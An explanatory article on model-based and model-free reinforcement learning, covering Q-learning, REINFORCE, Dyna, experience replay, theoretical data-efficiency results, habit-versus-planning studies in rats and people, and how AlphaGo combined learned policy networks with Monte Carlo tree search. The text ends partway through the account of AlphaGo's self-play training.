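# Model-based and model-free reinforcement learning, and how AlphaGo combined tree search with learned judgement

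## What do "model-based" and "model-free" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns what to do from rewards, without a teacher showing it the right action. The program acts, receives a number that measures how good the immediate result was, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers divide the methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based method uses a model to predict what actions will lead to. A model-free method learns from experience which actions or situations are good, without predicting what will follow from them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, drew on both by combining a search through possible future moves with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

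### Agents, rewards and values

The standard vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (such as the position on a Go board, or a robot's location and battery charge), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), then describes the whole environment. It gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. An agent that has this function, or an approximation to it, has a model.

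A policy, written π, gives for each state the probability of taking each action. The agent's aim is a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

A value function estimates expected return. The state value v(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A state that always gives a low reward may still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it.

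Values at neighbouring states constrain one another, and this is what makes them computable. The value of a state equals the reward the agent can expect on the next step, plus the discounted value of wherever it can expect to land. In symbols this is the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The sum runs over every action a, next state s′ and reward r. We can check it by hand with one of Sutton and Barto's examples, in which an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. The centre square has value 0.7, its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and stepping from the centre to any of them gives no reward. The average of the four neighbours' values is 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the centre's value of 0.7.

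The equation for the best possible policy is the same, except that it takes the maximum over actions instead of averaging over the actions that π might take. Q-learning and value iteration, described below, are ways of solving this second version.

### Learning without a model

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each real step, from s by action a to reward r and next state s′, it makes one correction:

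Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, made up of the reward received and the best the agent currently expects from then on. The bracket is therefore an error, and the step size α, a small number such as 0.1, sets the fraction of it that each update removes. The update does not use the function p. The agent does not need to know how likely s′ was, because over many visits the likely outcomes occur more often and so affect the estimate more. In the table version the estimates converge to the optimal values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. To meet the first condition, agents usually take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally.

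Q-learning stores the values of actions, so an agent can choose between them without a model. An agent that stored only the values of states would also need to know which state each action leads to. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses player that learns state values by trial and error. It has no model of its opponent, but it still needs the rules of the game as a one-move model, to see which position each of its own moves produces.

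Other model-free methods adjust the policy itself. In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the policy has parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, for instance). The agent plays an episode to its end and then, for each action it took, makes the update

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Here G is the return that followed the action, and the gradient ∇ ln π is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The update raises an action's probability more when a higher return followed it.

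Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), starting with even odds at θ = 0. Going left gives a reward of 10, going right gives 6, and α = 0.1. One trip to the left raises the chance of going left from 50 to about 62 per cent. One trip to the right instead raises the chance of going right to about 57 per cent, because 6 is also positive. The method favours left only because the larger reward produces a larger update. Practitioners therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return. With a baseline of 8, left counts as +2 and right as −2, so both trips move the policy towards left. The baseline does not change the average direction of the update, but it can greatly reduce the noise, which is the main weakness of plain REINFORCE.

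### Planning with a model

Planning, in Sutton and Barto's definition, is any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Value iteration is the textbook case. It begins with arbitrary guesses v₀ and sweeps repeatedly through all the states, replacing each value by

vₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ vₖ(s′) ]

with the maximum over actions a and the sum over next states and rewards. Nothing happens in the real environment while it runs.

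For example, suppose a rat starts at junction 1 of a small maze. Turning left takes it to junction 2, where left gives a reward of 0 and right gives 4. Turning right takes it to junction 3, where left gives 2 and right gives 3. With γ = 1 and all values starting at zero, the first sweep sets the value of junction 2 to 4 and the value of junction 3 to 3. The second sweep sets the value of junction 1 to the larger of these, 4. A third changes nothing, so the computation is finished, and the best route is left and then right.

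Value iteration's update is similar to the one in Q-learning, a resemblance Sutton and Barto emphasise. Both improve a value by looking at what comes next and copying value backwards. Q-learning moves the old value part of the way towards the one outcome that occurred, whereas value iteration weighs every outcome the model allows and replaces the old value outright. Value iteration must also visit every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million updates a second would take about three million years. Planning methods for large problems therefore have to be more selective about which states they compute values for.

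### What happens when a reward changes

The difference between model-based and model-free methods is easiest to see when the world changes. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. Going left has always brought a reward of 10 and going right 6, so it goes left. Then the reward on the left falls to 0.

Once the reward for left is changed from 10 to 0 in a planner's model, the planner compares 0 with 6 and goes right at once. A model-free learner has no such entry to change. It stores an estimate for left, Q = 10, and can revise it only by going left and receiving nothing. Because the choice ends the episode, the Q-learning update has no next-state term and changes the estimate to Q + 0.1(r − Q). The estimate for left then falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90, so the learner must go left five more times before left looks worse than right, losing 30 points of reward.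 A step size of 0.5 would reduce the delay to one trip, but it would also make the estimate fluctuate more when rewards are noisy. Plain REINFORCE, without a baseline, learns nothing from going left, because a return of 0 makes the whole update zero. Its policy changes only when it happens to go right.

The planner has an advantage here partly because it was told about the change. If it had to find out for itself, it would need at least one trip to the left, and it would need all five if its model averaged past rewards with the same step size of 0.1. A model helps more when the change is further from the decision. Suppose the rat in the maze above is put directly into the box that used to hold 4 and finds 1. Its reward model now holds the new number, so it can work out without walking the route that the left branch at junction 1 is worth 1 and the right branch 3, and that it should go right.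 A Q-learning agent (α = 0.1, always taking the action with the highest estimate) has to run the maze. Its estimate for the last turn falls below 3 after four runs, but its estimate at junction 1, where it chooses between the branches, takes twelve because it learns from the estimate for the last turn rather than directly from the reward.

Psychologists have used the same logic to test which kind of control an animal is using. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment in which Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When the lever was returned, no longer delivering pellets, those rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never led to illness. Most researchers think the rats were planning, using their knowledge that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets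 caused nausea, though some psychologists dispute this cognitive interpretation. Adams (1982) found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed much less after the pellets had made them ill, while rats trained with 500 hardly changed. Long practice seems to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit, which is roughly like acting on a stored action value.

### Three distinctions within model-based methods

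"Model-based" covers systems that differ in ways that matter a great deal for what they can do, and discussions often run these differences together.

An agent's model can be programmed or learned. In Go or chess, a programmer can write down the rules, and the model is exact. A robot has to learn from data what its motors do. The simplest way to learn a model is to count outcomes. If an action in some state has led to state s′ in 8 cases out of 10, the model gives s′ a probability of 0.8. Larger problems need a neural network or another function that can generalise to states the agent has not met, and planning then has to work despite the model's mistakes.

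Researchers disagree about whether a method counts as model-based if its model is supplied rather than learned. Hester and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas, describe a model-based method as one that learns a model from experience and then plans with it, which would exclude a Go program that has the rules built in. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), a survey, includes both kinds. It defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, whether known or learned. An agent with a model can return to the same state and try a different action, whereas an agent in the real world has to continue from wherever its last action took it. For model-based reinforcement learning, the survey also requires a "global" solution, meaning a learned policy or value function that covers all states. Under this definition, a search program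 that works out each move afresh and discards the result is planning, not doing reinforcement learning, even if it learned its model. The wider definition suits AlphaGo's family of programs better, since they mainly learned the policy and the values.

A program can plan when it has to choose an action, starting from its current state and using the result to pick that one action. Chess programs do this, and may look dozens of moves ahead. A program can also plan in the background, using its model to improve a stored policy or value function, so that it only has to look up the answer when it acts.

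Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic background planner. In its simplest version, Dyna-Q, each real step sets off the following sequence:

1. The agent acts, observes the reward and next state, and makes an ordinary Q-learning update.
2. It records in its model that this action in this state led to that reward and next state.
3. It then picks, n times over, a state and action it has tried before, looks up the predicted result, and makes the same Q-learning update as if the event had just happened again.

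With n = 0, this is plain Q-learning. Sutton and Barto report that in a maze of 47 states, the agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-best performance with n = 0, about five with n = 5 and about three with n = 50.

Dyna-Q's response to the changed reward also falls between the model-free and model-based ones. After a single trip to the left, the estimate is 9 and the model records a reward of 0 for that action. Four simulated visits then bring the estimate down to 5.90. These are the same five corrections as before, but only one required a real trip. The benefit depends on the model being up to date. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but the Dyna-Q agent never took it because its model didn't include the shortcut and further planning only confirmed the old route.

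A program can do both kinds of planning. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, chose its moves by search and also trained its network on the results of that search.

Systems differ in how easily someone can identify a model inside them. In Dyna-Q, the model is a table and the planning is a loop that a programmer wrote. Moerland and colleagues call such methods explicit. In implicit methods, training shapes the model, the planning procedure or both, solely to produce good values or actions. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, sits between the two. Its search is ordinary written code, but the model it searches is a neural network trained to predict quantities such as future value, and the network's internal states need not resemble board positions. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which Arthur Guez and colleagues built in 2019, is a recurrent network, meaning that it feeds its output back in for further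 processing. It has no component designed for planning, yet after training it did better when it had more rounds of computation before acting, as a planner would. Guez and colleagues called this "model-free planning". The improvement suggests that the network plans, but establishing whether it represents future states requires examining its internal workings.

These three differences are largely independent, so calling a system "model-based" doesn't specify most of its design. Moerland and colleagues classify both Dyna-Q and AlphaGo Zero as model-based, although Dyna-Q learns a table and plans in the background, while AlphaGo Zero had exact rules and planned at every move.

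### Where the two labels break down

A learner that replays past experience is the hardest case for the two-way split. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games, stores each transition it experiences (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. It then draws old transitions from the buffer and applies Q-learning updates to them. Nearly everyone calls DQN model-free, but its training loop is very close to Dyna's, as van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) showed in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*. They wrote out a generic algorithm that alternates between taking real steps and making updates on transitions drawn from a "model". The algorithm is Dyna if that "model" is a learned predictor and DQN if it is the replay buffer.

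Dyna-Q resembles experience replay in more than the structure of its code. It looks up only states and actions it has already tried, and its table returns whatever happened last time, so the table is a replay buffer with one record for each state-action pair. More generally, van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a model that matched past experience perfectly would produce exactly the same updates as replay if the agent consulted it only at states it had visited.

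A model-free method can compute the values implied by the model that best fits its data, without building that model. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with eight short episodes. In one, the agent starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B and end at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. B's estimated value is 6/8, or 0.75. A method that averages complete returns gives A a value of 0, because that is the only return seen from A. Someone who built a model from the data would give A a value of 0.75, because A has always led to B. A model-free method that corrects each state's value towards the reward plus the value of the next state also arrives at 0.75 for A, if it replays the eight episodes until its estimates settle.

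Whether replay counts as planning depends on the definition. Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data, which includes replay. Sutton and Barto require planning to take a model as input, so under their definition replay counts only if a set of stored transitions is a model. Moerland and colleagues say that it can be regarded as one, and that there is little difference between the two.

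A replay buffer still differs from a model because it contains only what the agent has already experienced. In any complex environment, the current state will almost never have occurred before in exactly the same form, so the agent cannot use replay to look ahead from it. Nor can it use replay to find out what would have happened had it acted differently, unless it once did. A Go program that has the rules can do both from any position, and it needs this ability to search when choosing a move.

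A replay learner also adapts to the changed reward more slowly than Dyna-Q, which overwrote its single record on the first visit. Suppose the replay learner's buffer holds a hundred old records of going left and receiving 10. When it goes left again and receives 0, it adds that record to the buffer. Almost every record of "left" that it then replays pulls the estimate back up towards 10, until new experience has crowded out the old.

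## What does each approach gain, and what does it cost?

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) starts from a common rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data than model-based ones but usually perform better in the end, because errors in a model don't limit them. Theory supports the claim about data, with some important conditions, but experiments have weakened the claim about final performance. The rule also leaves out how much computation each decision takes and how much work is needed to adapt to a new goal.

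### Data, computation, new goals and final performance

A model-based learner can get more out of each step of experience. When a robot moves, it observes the new position and speed of every joint, and a model can learn from all of those numbers. REINFORCE learns only from the return, which is a single number. But *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model usually has more parameters to fit, and that some of its training may go towards parts of the environment that don't affect reward. A model of a video game might learn to predict the drifting clouds in the background.

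Model-free agents need less computation to choose an action. Once trained, they look up a value or run a network once for each decision, whereas a planner that considers four actions at each of ten steps has about a million sequences to compare. Background planning does this computation during training instead, but the amount can still be large. SimPLe, a 2019 program that learned to play Atari games inside a simulation it had also learned, used 15.2 million simulated steps alongside about 100,000 real ones.

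When only the goal changes, a planner adapts faster than a model-free learner. An intermediate method, the successor representation, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future. Multiplying these visit counts by the new rewards gives new values without any search. However, those values are for the old policy, and the visit counts become wrong if a path opens or closes.

A learned model is also less useful for a new goal if the goal takes the agent into situations unlike those in the model's training data. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy and measured its error on increasingly different policies. The error grew with the difference, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

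A model-based learner's final performance depends on whether its model's errors ever go away. If a robot's model always overstates how well its feet grip the floor, more planning will not stop it from falling. A model-free learner keeps correcting its estimates against what happened. Model-based methods don't have this disadvantage in Go, because the rules are an exact model of the game.

### What the theory proves

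In problems small enough for a table, the two approaches differ only modestly in how much data they need. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries and a table of action values only 10,000, yet learning the larger table does not take a thousand times as much experience. In the results that Tu and Recht summarise, the best guarantee for a model-free method required about H times as much data as the best model-based one, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This gap did not depend on the number of states or actions.

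Tu and Recht themselves studied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of n numbers, the control u is a list of d numbers, and the system moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise

The learner does not know the matrices A and B, and pays a cost that grows with the square of the state's distance from zero. The model-based method estimates A and B by least squares and computes the best controller as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method is REINFORCE. On one family of these problems, after N episodes of T steps each, the expected cost above the optimum scales as follows, with constant factors left out:

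| Method | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| Model-based | at most nd/N |
| REINFORCE, effectively no baseline | at least T²dn³/N |
| REINFORCE, state value as baseline | at least Tdn²/N |
| REINFORCE, using advantages | at least d²n/N |

For n = 10, d = 4 and T = 50, the three versions of REINFORCE need roughly 250,000, 500 and 4 times as many episodes as the model-based method. Even the factor of 4 understates the gap, because Tu and Recht gave REINFORCE the true advantage of each action, which is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the value of the state. In practice, a learner would have to estimate these advantages, since computing them exactly requires the dynamics, which a model-free method does not model. Tu and Recht also proved that no learner using the same kind of controller could improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor.

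The assumptions favour the model-based method. The real system and the model are both linear, so with enough data the model becomes exactly right. The controller is not penalised for large actions, and its actions are strong enough to cancel the state at every step. Tu and Recht chose this restriction because it guarantees that REINFORCE converges to the best controller. The results also describe the limit of very many episodes, so they are of little use for predicting performance in the first hundred.

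Sun and colleagues proved that the gap can be much larger. They constructed a family of at most 2^H problems, each H steps long, with total reward between 0 and 1. A model-based algorithm that is given the family can come within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes that grows only polynomially in H and 1/ε. A model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes, which is about a billion when H = 30. If it uses substantially fewer, then on at least one problem in the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a policy that falls more than 0.5 short of the best.

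In these problems a state consists of H variables, each with four possible values, so for H = 30 there are about 10¹⁸ states. But each variable's next value depends on the current value of only one variable, so a learner that models the variables separately has only small tables to fill in.

The result depends on how Sun and colleagues define "model-free". Their model-free algorithm has access to a state only through the numbers that a given set of candidate value functions or policies assigns to it, so it cannot distinguish two states on which all the candidates agree. This restriction has no effect when values are stored in a table, because the set of all possible value functions is enough to tell every state apart. Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of candidates can also remove the gap, so the theorem need not apply to a large neural network that takes the whole screen as input.

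The two learners also start from different assumptions. The model-based learner's candidates must include the true model, while the model-free learner's need only include the best value function or policy, which is usually a much weaker requirement. The theorem therefore proves that a model can save an exponential amount of data if the learner already has a suitable class of models, which is often difficult to find.

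### How errors accumulate in a long simulation

If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 90 per cent.

Requiring every predicted step to be correct is a strict test, since many errors do not affect the decision. But one error can cause others. After a wrong prediction, the model makes its next prediction from a state that may never occur in reality and is unlike anything in its training data.

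Janner and colleagues derived a bound on the damage. If the policy is the same one that collected the data, the real return is at least the simulated return minus

2γ · r · ε / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward and ε measures the model's error per step (the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities). The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It appears squared because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to go wrong, and each error then affects more of the rewards that follow.

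With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 198. The highest possible return is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Such bounds describe the worst case, and Janner and colleagues call their own analysis overly pessimistic. They also recorded 450 steps of hopping by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and ran the same actions through the learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular up-and-down motion gradually disappeared.

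### Why planners select overestimates

A planner compares many options and takes the one that looks best, so on average it overestimates the value of its choice, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 on average. With 100 actions the highest is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

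The planner can still do better than it would by choosing at random. Suppose the true values of the ten actions also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the action that looks best then appears to be worth about 2.2 but is really worth about 1.1, so the planner gets about half the value it expects.

Q-learning has the same problem, because its update takes a maximum over estimated values. A standard correction, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set's estimate for the chosen action has no upward bias. In the example where all ten actions are worth 0, that estimate averages 0.

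With a learned model the problem is often worse, because the errors are largest where data are scarce. A policy trained inside the model can move towards those areas if the model wrongly predicts high rewards there. Researchers call this model exploitation. A common defence is an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the data. The models tend to disagree where data are scarce, so a policy cannot rely on the mistake of any one of them.

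Some bias remains even with an exact model. A Go program cannot search to the end of the game from most positions, so it has to estimate who is winning. A search that picks the highest of many estimates can pick an overestimate.

### Short simulations or replayed experience?

Janner and colleagues addressed both problems by keeping the simulations short. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), repeats the following steps:

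1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on all the real experience so far.
2. Act in the real environment and store what happens.
3. Pick many states from the stored experience and simulate k steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions and a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicting each result.
4. Train the policy on the simulated steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method.

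With k = 1, this is close to Dyna. Every simulation starts from a real state, so the agent can learn about a task 1,000 steps long without simulating 1,000 steps in a row.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. Across the benchmark tasks, it ended up performing about as well as the best model-free methods, contrary to the rule of thumb. MBPO makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, far more than SAC usually does. To test whether this explained the gain, Janner and colleagues ran SAC alone on Hopper with as many updates. SAC learned only slightly faster, so most of the gain came from the simulated data.

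The best schedule on Hopper lengthened the simulations from 1 to 15 steps over the course of training, but single-step simulations gave much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step simulations were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation and found little. On Hopper, returns in the model closely tracked real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

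In the same month, van Hasselt and colleagues argued that replaying real experience should do at least as well as a model that only generates steps from states the agent has already visited. They were challenging SimPLe, whose creators had reported that it learned from less data than Rainbow DQN, an improved version of DQN. Rainbow's settings suited training runs of 50 million steps, while SimPLe had about 100,000, or two hours of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore changed three settings so that Rainbow learned after every step instead of every fourth, began replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and added up 20 steps of real reward instead of 3 before relying on an estimated value.

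The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score over 26 games after 70,000 steps. By 100,000 steps its median score was about 25 per cent higher, and it was ahead in 17 of the games. It had replayed 3.2 million stored steps, about a fifth as many as SimPLe had simulated, and each replayed step took less computation than a simulated one. SimPLe's earlier advantage had come largely from being compared with a poorly tuned competitor.

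This does not overturn the MBPO result. In MBPO, the current policy chooses the simulated actions, so they may include actions the agent has never tried in those states, which a replay buffer would not contain. The tasks also differ, since a model of a simulated robot predicts a fairly short list of joint positions and speeds, while SimPLe had to predict whole screens.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that simulated steps can make learning unstable. In a simplified version of their example, an agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. The model predicts that state 1 leads to state 2, but the agent draws only state 1 from its stored experience. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update moves w towards 1.98w and increases it by 9.8 per cent. Updates at state 2 would move w back towards 0, but the agent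 never makes them. Replaying whole episodes of real experience avoids this, because state 2 then appears in the data as often as the agent reached it. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that such replay is stable when the estimates are linear, as they are here. They stress that instability is only a possibility, and it did not occur in SimPLe.

They think a model is better used to look ahead from the current state and choose an action. In a small maze of four rooms, their agent needed fewer steps to complete 100 episodes when it searched further ahead. Model errors also do less harm when the model is used this way. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the agent goes there, finds a wall, and has the data it needs to correct the model. If the model's predictions were used for training instead, the agent would treat the imaginary shortcut as real experience.

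### How a brain might choose between habit and planning

Animals face the same trade-off, and some evidence suggests that their brains use both methods. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that, for each action, the brain uses the estimate from whichever of two systems is less uncertain. One system, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, learns what leads to what and searches through the possibilities. The other, which they associate with the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stores action values.

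In one set of simulations, the planning system's estimates are more certain early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. The simulations assume that a brain cannot explore every possibility, so each step of search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none. After long training, stored values therefore become the more reliable guide to actions far from the reward.

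This accounts for the habit that Adams found in rats after long training. It also fits two exceptions. Rats that had learned a different action for each of two foods still responded to the change after long training. The theory's explanation is that their experience was spread more thinly over more possibilities. Rats also still responded after long training when the action was entering the food tray, which is only one step from the reward, although this result was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

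Studies of brain damage in rats provide more direct evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remained sensitive to a food's loss of value even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex were insensitive to it even after moderate training. So each kind of behaviour can occur without the other. The rule for choosing between the systems has weaker support, because the shift to habit in the simulations depends on the assumed search error, and Daw, Niv and Dayan aimed to explain the general pattern of results, not to fit the exact numbers.

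### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task to separate the two strategies in people. Each of 17 participants completed about 200 trials. A trial began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. A usually led to one pair of further options and B to another, but 30 per cent of the time each led to the opposite pair. The participant then chose one option from the pair and either won money or did not. Each option's chance of winning drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

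Trials with a rare transition help distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A preceded a reward, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads more reliably to the winning option.

The participants showed both tendencies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of value, although many researchers had thought it signalled purely model-free prediction errors. The model-based part was larger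 in people whose choices were more model-based. This fits poorly with the idea of two separate systems that compete for control.

The 39 per cent does not measure how well people can plan, because planning earned hardly any extra money in the original task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes this flaw, which later versions of the task corrected. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude that people adjust their balance between the two strategies to the demands of the environment.

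A more basic criticism is that the apparently model-free choices may come from planning with a wrong model. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, replaced the abstract instructions with stories that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one version, participants played musicians who travelled by magic carpet to perform for genies. The median model-based weight was 0.76 and 0.79 in the two versions, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people.

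Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated pure planners with mistaken ideas about the task. One learned quickly after a common transition (a step size of 0.8) and slowly after a rare one (0.2). A win after a common transition therefore made it much more likely to repeat its choice, while a win after a rare one made it only slightly more likely to switch. Averaged over both, winning made it more likely to repeat, which is supposed to indicate model-free learning, and the standard analysis classified it as a mixture of the two strategies. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they showed the reverse error: under certain task designs, a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. In their main paper, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (2020), they concluded that the simple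 division into two strategies cannot explain behaviour in the task.

The instructions probably do not explain everything. When another laboratory gave the genie story to 59 people, their choices again showed a mixture, even after the experimenters excluded those who had misunderstood the task. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* similarly reports that participants assigned value to features of their actions that did not affect reward, and lost money by doing so, even though they had received detailed instructions and answered questions that checked their understanding.

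Even if people have a habit system, it may not store values as Q-learning does. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who were learning simple actions for reward. A combination of fast working memory and a slower habit-like process explained their choices best, and Collins argues that neither component is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks did not require planning several steps ahead, so the result mainly concerns the model-free half of the theory. The behavioural evidence that people sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit is therefore stronger than the evidence that their habits work like model-free reinforcement learning.

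## How did AlphaGo combine its neural networks with tree search?

AlphaGo planned with a tree search and combined it with a learned part, mainly neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Because its engineers had built both parts, they could switch off each one and measure how much weaker the program became, whereas psychologists have to infer from behaviour how much an animal plans and how much it relies on stored values.

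### Why search alone could not master Go

In Go, two players take turns to place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There is no luck and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play: +1 if the player to move can force a win and −1 if not. In principle, a program could compute this result by working backwards from the end of the game:

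v*(s) = max [ −v*(f(s, a)) ]

The maximum is over the legal moves a, and f(s, a) is the position that move a produces. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved.

Go has too many possible sequences of moves to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. Chess, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, has roughly 10¹²⁴.

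A search can reduce its depth by stopping after a few moves and estimating who is winning, and its breadth by examining only the promising moves. Looking four moves ahead in Go with all 250 options at each turn means examining about 3.9 billion positions. With only five options at each turn, a search can look almost 14 moves ahead by examining the same number of positions.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, estimated who was winning with a formula its programmers had designed by hand. Nobody had found a formula that worked well enough for Go, so from 2006 onwards Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. To evaluate a position, they played quick, partly random games from it to the end, called rollouts, and counted how many each side won. The best of these programs, such as Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached the level of strong amateurs by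 the time AlphaGo appeared.

### Training the networks

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and used learned networks to improve its judgement. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the Cornell computer scientist Sarah Dean (2026) describes the program's pieces as fairly standard and says the new idea was to plug the networks into the search.

Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict human moves. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. The 13-layer network received each position as 48 grids, each recording one kind of fact about every point on the board, and gave a probability for every legal move. Each training step adjusted the weights to make the human's actual move more probable. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57.0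 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best result from other research groups.

That version was too slow for AlphaGo to use. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The smaller network that AlphaGo used instead took 4.8 milliseconds and was right 55.4 per cent of the time. The slower network won 69 per cent of games against the smaller one when neither used search, but only 5 per cent when each guided AlphaGo's search, presumably because the search had time to examine far fewer positions.

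Even 4.8 milliseconds per move is too slow for rollouts, because a rollout of 150 moves would take 0.7 seconds and a search needs many thousands of them. So Silver and colleagues trained a separate rollout policy on 8 million human positions. It scored each candidate move with a weighted sum of small local patterns around that move and the previous one. The policy picked the human's move only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, so each processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second.

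Silver and colleagues next copied the human-imitating network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against only the latest version could have taught it to exploit that one opponent. After each game it learned by REINFORCE, with a return of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win therefore reinforced bad moves along with good ones, but over many games bad moves occur more often in losses.

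Self-play training took one day and about 1.28 million games. The resulting policy beat the policy trained to imitate human players in more than 80 per cent of games. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only to imitate people had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

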